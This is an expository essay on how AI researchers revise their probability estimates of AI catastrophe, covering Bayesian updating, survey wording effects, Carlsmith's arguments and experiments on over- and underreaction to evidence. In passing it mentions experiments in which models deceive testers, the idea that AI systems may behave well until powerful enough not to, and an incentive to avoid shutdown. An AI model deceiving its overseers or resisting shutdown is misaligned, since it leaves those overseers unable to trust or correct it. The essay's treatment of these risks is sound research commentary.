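# How AI researchers change their estimates of AI risk when they read technical papers

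## What a credence in AI risk is and how it is measured

AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or some similarly permanent, severe harm. People who study AI disagree widely about how large it is. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group of sceptics put it at 0.1% and a group of concerned participants put it at 25%. AI researchers keep publishing experiments that seem relevant to this risk, such as studies of models that deceive their testers or of training methods that remove a dangerous habit. It is hard to establish whether these papers change their readers' estimates, as one would expect, because few researchers write down an estimate before they read a paper, and because the number people give depends partly on how they are asked.

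A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 100%. The credence a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the *prior*, the credence afterwards is the *posterior*, and an *update* is the change from one to the other. How large the update should be depends on the *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, connects these quantities most simply in terms of odds:

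posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Take a reader whose prior for an AI catastrophe is 5%. In odds, that is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The reader then meets a result that is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 19, which is a probability of 3/22, or about 13.6%. A result that is equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of one and should leave the reader at 5%, however alarming it is to read. (The rule also limits how a credence may move over a series of papers, e.g. a reader cannot consistently expect the next one to push it up.)

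### From a paper to a risk estimate

The arithmetic is easy once the reader has a figure such as "three times as likely", but technical papers do not provide one, because almost none of them measure anything close to a catastrophe. A typical paper reports that certain models kept up a deception in 85% of trials in a certain test. To use that figure in a risk estimate, the reader has to accept that the result is sound, that it will hold for future systems powerful enough to do great damage, and that, if it does hold, it makes catastrophe more or less likely. Lohn similarly argues that an expert can know the 85% figure without knowing when a model would deceive anyone in practice or how society would respond.

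Doubt at any link shrinks the update. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the first link. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that an argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The reader averages the credence they would hold if the argument were sound and the credence they would hold if it were not, weighting each by the probability of that case. The same averaging works for the whole chain. Suppose the reader above would go to 13.6% if every link held and would stay at 5% if any link broke. If they are 80% sure that the result is sound and have no other doubts, their posterior is 11.9%. If they also give only even odds that a sound result carries over to future systems, it falls to 8.5%. If they give even odds on the last link too, that the behaviour would matter for catastrophe at all,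 it falls to 6.7%. With these doubts, the reader is right to raise their estimate by less than two percentage points, even though they would nearly triple it if every link held.

The chain also limits how far any single paper can move the reader's credence. With those same doubts, the reader gives the whole chain a 20% chance of holding. Even a result that would prove catastrophe certain if every link held could raise this reader's credence only to 24%. Repeating the experiment helps test the first link but does little to test the other two.

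Ord and colleagues consider a different case, in which a report puts the chance of a disaster at around one in a billion and doubt about the report raises the reader's estimate. If the chance that the report contains a fatal flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the reader should end at just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. So a reader can adopt a paper's claim that AI risk is practically zero only if the paper's argument is very reliable. For a reader who starts at 5%, the small addition from possible flaws hardly matters,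 and doubt mainly keeps the estimate near that prior.

### What a single number leaves out

A credence is a single number, so it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. Lohn, who writes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die. An observer who has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, could reasonably estimate the probability of a star as 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, and as many as four could have one, since three sides are still unseen. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief and 4/6 the Plausibility. The gap between them comes from ignorance, which Lohn argues is the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk.

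Two people can both say 25% and mean different things. One might be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that none will come. The other might have 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of none and 99.6% ignorance, which also gives 25% because 0.1 is a quarter of the 0.4 that remains when ignorance is excluded. A researcher could move from the second state to something like the first over a year of reading and report 25% both times, so the reported probability would not show the update. Lohn proposes also asking how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. The large surveys have mostly continued to ask for a probability. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* that this is worthwhile because policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, and the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

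### Whose credences

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of machine-learning researchers. In 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. Only about a tenth said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

*AI safety researchers* work on preventing AI systems from causing harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, of whom 9%, or about ten people, were AI safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the safety researchers' average response to the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry.

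*Superforecasters* have a record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually on world affairs, and most have no technical background in AI. The main evidence on their estimates of AI risk comes from the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought them together with experts in fields relevant to existential risk (Forecasting Research Institute, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also report that the experts were more pessimistic, most of all about AI. Neither median is directly comparable with the figures from AI Impacts,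 because its questions also count "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and mostly set no date.

### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned its survey respondents to one of three versions of its extinction question. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. The second limited this to the next 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third asked only about catastrophes that come from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. A group with consistent credences could not give a higher probability in the third version than in the first, because loss of control covers only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the first.

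Every version of the question produced a median of at least 5%, which AI Impacts reads as a sign of robustness. That seems fair as support for the claim that ordinary AI researchers do not dismiss the risk. But changing a few words doubled the median, which makes updates harder to detect, since a paper would have to be rather influential to have as large an effect. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same 5% median as everybody else, and some of them may have had no credence before they took the survey.

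How a survey asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's full report on the 2022 tournament, includes a public survey of 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median for human extinction was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

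The comparison cannot separate the effects of the format and the examples, because both changed at once. Format alone is known to have an effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally perceive "1 in 20" as riskier than "5%", so someone who wants to express a faint worry would have to choose a smaller number in the odds format. But much of the gap of nearly six orders of magnitude is probably due to *anchoring*, the habit of staying too close to a starting number or example. Anchoring may push estimates up as well as down, since being asked for a percentage encourages people to give whole numbers between 1 and 99.

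The expert surveys may have the same problem, since neither the experts nor the superforecasters in the tournament answered the odds version. AI Impacts doubts that asking for odds would change AI researchers' answers much. It argues that a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, hardly to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which would be strange if the 5% answers stood for much smaller estimates, and those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good arguments against the idea that people round badly, but weaker ones against the possibility that many respondents have only a vague sense that the risk is unlikely but not absurd, and give whatever number seems natural in the answer format. Only the same experiment with researchers would settle the question, and AI Impacts knows of no replication of the original.

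Reports can also misstate what respondents estimated. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks about 300 experts for forecasts. An early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The panel's first report, in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the 23% was a predicted share of votes. A panelist might give rapid progress a 20% chance and think that 90% of colleagues would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it even if it did not. For this panelist, the expected share of votes would be 26% and the single most likely share would be 10%, so neither would match the panelist's 20% estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

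After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the wording in its report within weeks. It had asked the question indirectly because it can score a forecast of votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on which scenario came true. But at least one respondent said publicly that they had misread the question, and nobody can tell from the correction which question the others thought they were answering. Although the item was about the speed of progress rather than risk, anyone who compares its 23% with a later, plainly worded probability could report an update that nobody made.

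### When a change is only noise

People's estimates are unstable even when the question is well worded. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, describes two ways of asking when machines will reach a milestone. One asks for the year by which the chance reaches a given level, such as 50%, and the other asks for the chance by a given year. The two are logically equivalent, but the answers differed on every prediction question. Estimates of very small probabilities are even less stable. Morris notes that people tend to treat an unlikely event as impossible until someone asks them to think about it, and then to give it too much weight. If so, a paper about AI catastrophe could raise a reader's estimate just by bringing the subject to mind, whatever its findings.

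Summary figures can also exaggerate how much people change their estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked 89 people for their estimates before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose by about six points. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median jumped because it crossed from one range into the next. In repeated surveys of researchers, the median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because different people answer each time.

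### The evidence that would be ideal

The cleanest test would be to ask a group of AI researchers for their credence in a catastrophe, give half of them a particular technical paper and the other half an unrelated one, and then ask everyone again, preferably once more some weeks later. The second group's answers would show how much credences change without the paper. Asking about each link in the chain would show where an update had stopped.

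Studies in other fields have come close to this. In *Understanding education policy preferences*, officials in developing countries guessed the effect of an education programme, learned what a study had found, and then said what effect they would expect from the same programme in their own country. The last question tests how they apply a finding from one setting to another. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* followed research teams that analysed data on religion and well-being. Afterwards, 45% of the teams found the hypothesis more plausible than before, 10% found it less plausible and 45% did not change their view. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, psychology researchers' average belief in a theory was about 25% when no study had given a significant result and 33% when one had.

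No published study appears to have recorded the probability that the same researchers gave for AI risk just before and just after reading a given technical paper. The closest is a survey by Field, in which AI experts rated nine statements, read one of four short texts chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish the change from chance. The texts were essays and journalism that took under five minutes to read, and the ratings measured agreement, not probability. Only 87 people remained after the reading, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

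The Harvard survey asked for probabilities, but it was about a talk, and most of the audience did not work in research. Ten of the 89 respondents described themselves as experts, of whom eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares put the strength of this evidence at a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, because if experts who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, two would both lower them a quarter of the time.

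## How a consistent reader's credence should move

If a reader updates by Bayes' rule, their credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely they think it is. Writing C₀ for the credence now and C₁ for the credence after the next piece of evidence,

C₀ = E[C₁]

where E stands for the expected value, i.e. the weighted average. To see why, suppose a laboratory is about to test whether a model keeps up a deception under questioning. The reader's probability of catastrophe is the chance of a positive result times the probability of catastrophe given that result, plus the same product for a null result. Those two conditional probabilities are the credences the reader will hold after reading the paper, so today's credence is already their average.

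Suppose again that a reader starts at 5% and that a positive result is three times as likely if the risk is real, with a 90% chance if it is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Leaving aside doubts about the paper, the reader should expect a positive result 33% of the time, and it would raise their estimate to 13.6%. A null result, which they should expect 67% of the time, should lower it to about 0.75%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by how likely each result is, is 5%, so a reader who would be alarmed by the positive result must be reassured by the null result. In the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, which applies these rules to AI, Joe Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person in 2018 who broke them by being willing to accept experiments as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort.

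A consistent person can sometimes predict which way their credence will move. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their credence will rise to 100%. They can't adopt the higher figure in advance, because there is a 1% chance that their credence will fall to zero, and the likely gain of one point exactly balances the unlikely loss of 99. The reader at 5% is in a similar position, since they think the experiment has a two-in-three chance of lowering their estimate. In general, people who think a catastrophe is unlikely should expect to become slowly less worried, with a small chance of becoming much more worried.

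### How far a low estimate can rise

The same averaging limits the chance that a consistent reader's credence will grow by a given factor. Let p be the credence now and q the chance that it will reach x times p. The average future credence is at least q × x × p, which is its value if the credence falls to zero in every other case. Since the average must equal p, q can be at most 1/x. This limit covers the chance of *ever* reaching x times p, because the argument also holds at the first moment the credence gets there.

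Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore give at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, at most 10% that it will ever reach 10%, and at most 2% that it will ever reach 50%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, at 0.38%, should have seen at most a 13% chance of ever reaching the median domain expert's 3%. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives survival a 0.01% chance, so they should be at least 99% sure that they will never raise that to 1%.

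For a single paper, the bound means that the larger the rise in a reader's estimate, the less they can have expected it. Going from 5% to 13.6% is a 2.7-fold rise, and a consistent reader can have given it a probability of at most 37% before reading the paper. A researcher who says everyone knew how the experiment would turn out, but nearly triples their estimate because of it, has made a mistake.

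Carlsmith gives the related example of a sceptic who puts the risk below one in a thousand because no leading journal has published the argument for it. If the sceptic sees a 10% chance that such a paper will appear in the next several years, and would put the risk above 1% if it did, that possibility alone contributes more than one in a thousand to their estimate today, so they should raise it before the paper appears.

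### Reacting to what one already expected

Most of Carlsmith's essay is about readers who know what is coming but leave it out of their estimate. He imagines a person in 2023 who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, this person will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their estimate before the model exists should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

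A researcher asked in 2023 to estimate AI risk may answer 10% on gut feeling, having seen nothing frightening yet. If they also think there is an 80% chance that a scary model will arrive, then to be consistent, their credence after it arrives can be at most 12.5%, because 0.8 × 12.5% = 10%.

A more careful person might split the question into the two cases and still go wrong. From a distance the scary model seems only a little worse than the alternative, so they guess 20% for that case and 10% for the other, which gives 18% overall. Then the model comes out and they find themselves at 50%. The mistake could cost them money. In 2023 they would have agreed to sell, for $30 if the model turned out scary, a ticket paying $100 in the event of catastrophe, since they expected to value the ticket at $20. When the time comes they value it at $50 and have to part with it for $30. (Carlsmith leaves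 aside how anyone would collect.)

Carlsmith found a version of this error in his own work. His 2021 report gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced, agentic systems would exist by then. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a risk of just under 8% if the systems are built, so the report implied about 92% confidence in safety once machines surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion. When Carlsmith imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. Under the 1/x bound, he could consistently have given less than even odds in 2021 to an increase that large.

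The division is a useful check for anyone with a low overall estimate of risk and a high estimate of future capabilities. It also shows which papers should change a reader's estimate of risk. A reader who already expects very capable systems should hardly change it when a paper reports another impressive but on-trend gain in capability, but could still change it in response to evidence about whether people can control such systems.

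### When a sceptic should expect more worry

Some people with low estimates of AI risk should expect to become more worried before they become less worried. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, you are in a boat on a river and 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence that you will die is 8%. But you should be 80% sure that you will see no sign, and that your credence will then rise to 10%.

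The estimate rises by only two percentage points, a factor of 1/0.8 or 1.25, because you have only become certain of something you already thought 80% likely. With Carlsmith's 2021 figures, the estimate would rise from 5% to about 7.7% as it became clear that advanced systems were coming. Someone who jumps to 50% after passing the place for the sign must have learned something about the size of the waterfall or have had the wrong estimate before.

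The example also depends on when the evidence arrives. If the boater could hear from a long way off whether the waterfall was big, good news about its size might offset the missing sign. Some people who worry about AI expect no warning, because they think systems will behave well until they are powerful enough not to. On that view, experiments on present models can't provide much comfort or alarm. Carlsmith thinks at least some clues will come in advance, but leaves their order open.

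### Measuring whether a credence moves too much

These rules are hard to check on real people, who seldom record what they expected to think later. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test that needs only the series of credences. The idea is that a consistent person who keeps changing their mind must be learning something, and so should become more certain on average.

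They define the *movement* of a series as the sum of its squared changes, and the *uncertainty* of a credence π as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Over any period, a consistent person's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. When a credence goes from π to π′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2π − 1)(π − π′). The expected value of this difference is zero because the expected value of π′ is π.

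The boat trip can serve as a small worked series:

| What happens | Probability | Credence in dying | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign appears | 20% | 8% → 0% | 0.0064 |
| No sign, small waterfall | 72% | 8% → 10% → 0% | 0.0104 |
| No sign, big waterfall | 8% | 8% → 10% → 100% | 0.8104 |

The average movement, weighted by probability, is 0.0736. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736 to zero.

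A reader of AI papers might go from 5% to 20% after an alarming result, return to 5% after a reassuring one, and do the same twice more. Each swing adds 0.0225 to their total movement, so the six add 0.135. The reader is no more certain than before, and a consistent person who starts at 5% can expect a total movement of at most 0.0475, even if they keep reading until the truth is known. This does not prove the reader is inconsistent, because by the reasoning behind the 1/x bound, a consistent reader could reach 0.135 up to 35% of the time. To lower that figure to 5%, the total would have to reach 0.95, which takes more than forty such swings. A single series also can't prove that a reader who barely moves is inconsistent, since some kinds of evidence would lead a consistent person through a long run of tiny steps.

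The test is more powerful with many people and many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteer forecasters who gave nearly 600,000 probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. The excess seems to be a stable personal trait, because those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second (a correlation of 0.23, or 0.71 among people who gave more probabilities than average). These events had outcomes during the study, but AI risk has no such outcome to check against. The test doesn't strictly need one, though.

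Excess movement can come from overreacting to new evidence or from giving too little weight to one's prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model the second case and find that the most recent evidence comes to dominate a person's beliefs. Such a person may even become less confident in a claim after reading evidence for it, because that evidence is weaker than the prior it partly displaces. Their estimate of AI risk would mostly reflect the last few papers they read.

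### Weak and strong evidence

Whether people react too much or too little seems to depend on how strong the evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) told 500 people recruited online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds and the other more spades, in proportions the participants knew. Participants saw the suit of a single card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. More accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. The researchers varied the proportions so that the correct probability for the more likely deck ranged from 50.5%, where the card provides almost no evidence, to 95.3%.

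Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as strong. Overreaction gave way to underreaction where the correct answer was 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, probably because hardly any used evidence weak enough to produce overreaction.

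If S is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, then the average participant behaved roughly as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. Applying this to a reader who starts at 5% gives the following:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct posterior | Posterior with the average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| 20 | 51.3% | 28.5% |

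These figures extrapolate from the experiment, which used a prior of 50%. A follow-up with another 500 people and priors of 50%, 33% and 25% found the same pattern, with the switch at 68%.

Most single papers on AI probably belong near the top of the table. The reader who doubted each link between a paper and a catastrophe ended at 6.7%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. With the average distortion, they would end at 7.1%. That difference hardly matters for one paper, but it accumulates over many. Twenty independent papers that each have a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should take a reader from 5% to 26%. If the reader exaggerates each one as participants exaggerated the cards, they end up at 50%. A rare decisive result would move the same reader much less than it should.

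This assumes that they take in the papers one at a time. When participants saw three cards together, they reacted less than to one card of the same total strength. A researcher who reads twenty papers as they come out might become more worried than one who reads a review of all twenty. In another part of the experiment, participants could buy up to three cards before guessing, at $0.50 for one, $1.50 for two and $3 for three (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler 2021, an earlier version of the paper). At these prices, it was best to buy none when the evidence was very weak and all three when it was fairly strong. People bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones. If researchers choose their reading in a similar way, they spend too much time on results that should barely affect their estimates.

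Unlike participants in the card-deck experiments, AI researchers aren't given the likelihood ratio. A third experiment came closer to their situation by asking 500 basketball fans to estimate each team's chance of winning after a made or missed shot. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, much weaker than a fourth-quarter one. Compared with estimates from past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. Augenblick and colleagues also applied the movement test to sports betting and stock-index options, where prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and generally too little when it was near. If AI risk is similar, this is another reason to expect overreaction, because any catastrophe may be many years away and most news about it is weak evidence.

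The researchers' theory applies only under certain conditions, and readers of AI papers may not meet some of them. People have to pay attention to the evidence, for instance, and a busy reader may ignore a weak paper entirely. They also have to know which hypothesis the evidence supports. A diamond clearly favours the deck with more diamonds, but when testers catch a model deceiving them, one reader may take it as proof that models deceive and another as proof that testers can catch them. The distortion was smaller among participants who did better on a short reasoning test and those who had more practice with the task, so AI researchers may be less prone to it. But they may also be surer of their own views, and in a pre-registered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found that people updated less when they overestimated the accuracy of their beliefs.

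### Whether to trust the later reaction

The rule that today's credence should match the average of the credences you might have tomorrow assumes that tomorrow's credence will be reasonable. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once on board. They should not raise their estimate beforehand. Perhaps the person who expects to be at 50% in front of a scary model should likewise stay at 10% and plan to ignore the fright.

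Carlsmith replies that he generally trusts his future self more, because that self will have more data and because some ideas are hard to grasp until one encounters what they describe. He compares a journalist who has the correct casualty figures with a soldier who knows from experience what a casualty is. If he met an advanced system and found it less frightening than he expected, he would likewise count that as evidence of lower risk. But he admits that direct experience can weaken a reaction as well as strengthen it. People get used to new abilities quickly, and a machine that once sounded alarming can seem ordinary when it arrives.

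One of his own examples is a reason not to trust gut reactions. In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 AI agents living in a game-like simulated town, where they held a Valentine's Day party, and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. A year earlier he would have thought it very likely that he would one day see such a system, and a friend had predicted it. He learned almost nothing new from the paper, and he counts the reaction as a mistake.

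The phobia and the scary model produce the same inconsistency, and the arithmetic cannot show whether the earlier or the later number is wrong. The important question is whether the encounter supplies information. Someone with a phobia learns nothing about the aircraft by boarding it, but a researcher who uses a new model may learn how it behaves when it fails, and can ask which of these details they would have predicted. If they would have predicted all of them, the new feeling is not evidence about AI. It may still show that they had never properly considered the question, in which case the earlier number should carry little weight.

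### Very small probabilities

The 1/x bound is strictest for people with tiny estimates, but it is also least reliable for them. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone who really held that credence should give at most one chance in 10,000 to ever reaching 0.2%, and one in 50,000 to ever reaching 1%. Thorstad has since called the figure too high, and he doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound.

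Carlsmith imagines someone being pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40, and the questioner accuses them of making a ten-billion-fold update on no evidence. The criticism is silly because the first number was a way of saying "no" and never came from a worked-out set of expectations. The survey in which a new answer format and a list of examples cut the median estimate of the probability of extinction by a factor of 750,000 suggests that many people's small probabilities of real disasters are not much better grounded. Carlsmith still thinks that rough numbers for AI risk, unlike those for the potato, are worth debating.

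Even ordinary-sized estimates can change from day to day without any news. Carlsmith reports that on some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument seems oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that which part changes over time. If so, a single answer is more like a sample of a person's views than a summary, and a researcher who wants to know whether a paper changed their mind would do better to compare their average estimates over several days before and after reading it.

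The bound is therefore more useful for detecting that something has gone wrong than for choosing the next estimate. Suppose a person with Thorstad's original figure sees several disturbing demonstrations and now thinks 20% is about right. Their old credence implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching that figure. Settling for a lower one to avoid looking inconsistent would only carry the old error forward. Carlsmith advises checking whether the earlier self knew something that the present one has forgotten and, if not, saying "oops" and changing the estimate. He applies this advice to his own 5%.

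## Which writings researchers find convincing

In 2022, a talk based on the report that contained Carlsmith's 5% estimate came last when machine-learning researchers rated eight introductions to AI safety. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) recruited 28 people from a random selection of authors at three major conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each participant went through all eight texts and talks and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

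The opening posts of Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* ranked first on all three questions. In them, Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, argues that larger models can behave in ways that smaller ones did not. Gates's own talk about interviewing AI researchers ranked next, along with an essay in which Sam Bowman urges language-model researchers to take safety seriously. Short pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard and Carlsmith's talk ranked lowest. In written comments, respondents repeatedly asked for empirical evidence and for the views of AI researchers, and complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. Gates and Burns concluded that researchers prefer technical material written by and for people in their own field.

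The ranking is uncertain. The average mark for liking was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2, and a reader of Gates and Burns calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order. They could see who had written each one, so some of their apparent preference for a technical style may have been a preference for respected authors.

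The larger problem is that nobody asked the 28 researchers how much each reading had changed their minds. The two pieces that argue most directly that AI poses a catastrophic risk, Cotra's and Carlsmith's, were the least popular, while Steinhardt's posts barely argue for this, so respondents may have objected to the conclusion rather than the style. High agreement ratings are also poor evidence that readers changed their estimates, because readers will agree with a text that repeats what they already believe. Cotra's essay scored near the bottom on agreement but about as well as Schulman's and Russell's on informativeness, so some researchers probably learned something from an argument they did not accept.

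None of the eight pieces reported a new experiment on an AI system. The comments suggest that these researchers would give more weight to a paper that did than to an essay, but the pilot did not test this.

### Lasting effects, by the reader's own account

A few months earlier, in February and March 2022, Gates had asked a larger group about changes of mind, interviewing 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Of these, 92 were chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. The interviews covered two arguments for concern about AI. One is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and the other is that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were split on whether each argument was valid.

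Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 82 replied. Just over half (51%) said it had, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The 51% is high for a single conversation, and it is more impressive because it was measured months later rather than right after the interview.

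The question allowed only yes or no, so the answers don't show the direction or size of any change. A yes could come from someone who had doubled their estimate of AI risk, found the arguments weaker than expected, or merely learned that alignment research exists. Respondents also had to remember what they used to think, and they were answering the person who had interviewed them. There was no comparison group of researchers who had spent the hour talking about something else.

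What people said in the interviews only partly predicted what happened afterwards. Those who said in the interview that they had changed their mind about something were more likely to report a lasting effect later (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). But none of those who later did something new at work had said in the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. Neither a researcher's sympathy for the arguments nor their forecast of when human-level AI would arrive predicted a lasting effect.

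The transcripts provide some evidence that does not depend on memory. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AI with general, human-level abilities would never exist, and nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases Gates's team checked, the estimate came after the denial, which suggests the person had reconsidered. Some of those who did not want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Technical papers can supply such examples, but the interviews tested only the effect of conversation.

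### Familiarity and concern

In Field's expert survey, respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to be more worried about AI, as we would expect if reading about the subject makes researchers more worried. Field took the survey's statements about AI from objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews, and also asked respondents how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety. 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to seek sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goal. 58% had at most heard of *scalable oversight*, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people.

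Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern cannot establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who work on it learn its vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and they were both very concerned and very familiar with the terms. The most concerned respondents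 also knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts, but few people would conclude that teaching them those concepts would reduce their concern.

Field's reading experiment is a better test of cause and effect, and it found no clear shift in concern. One of its four texts was Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which Gates and Burns had also used. Participants found it the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not detectably change their views more than the others did. A vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner had much the same effect as a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a favourable review is not good evidence that a text changed the reader's views. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", a complaint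 similar to comments in the 2022 pilot.

### Who moves after hearing the case

In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, how familiar respondents already were with the subject was strongly related to how much they changed their estimates of AI risk. The table leaves out the only respondent who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
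|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

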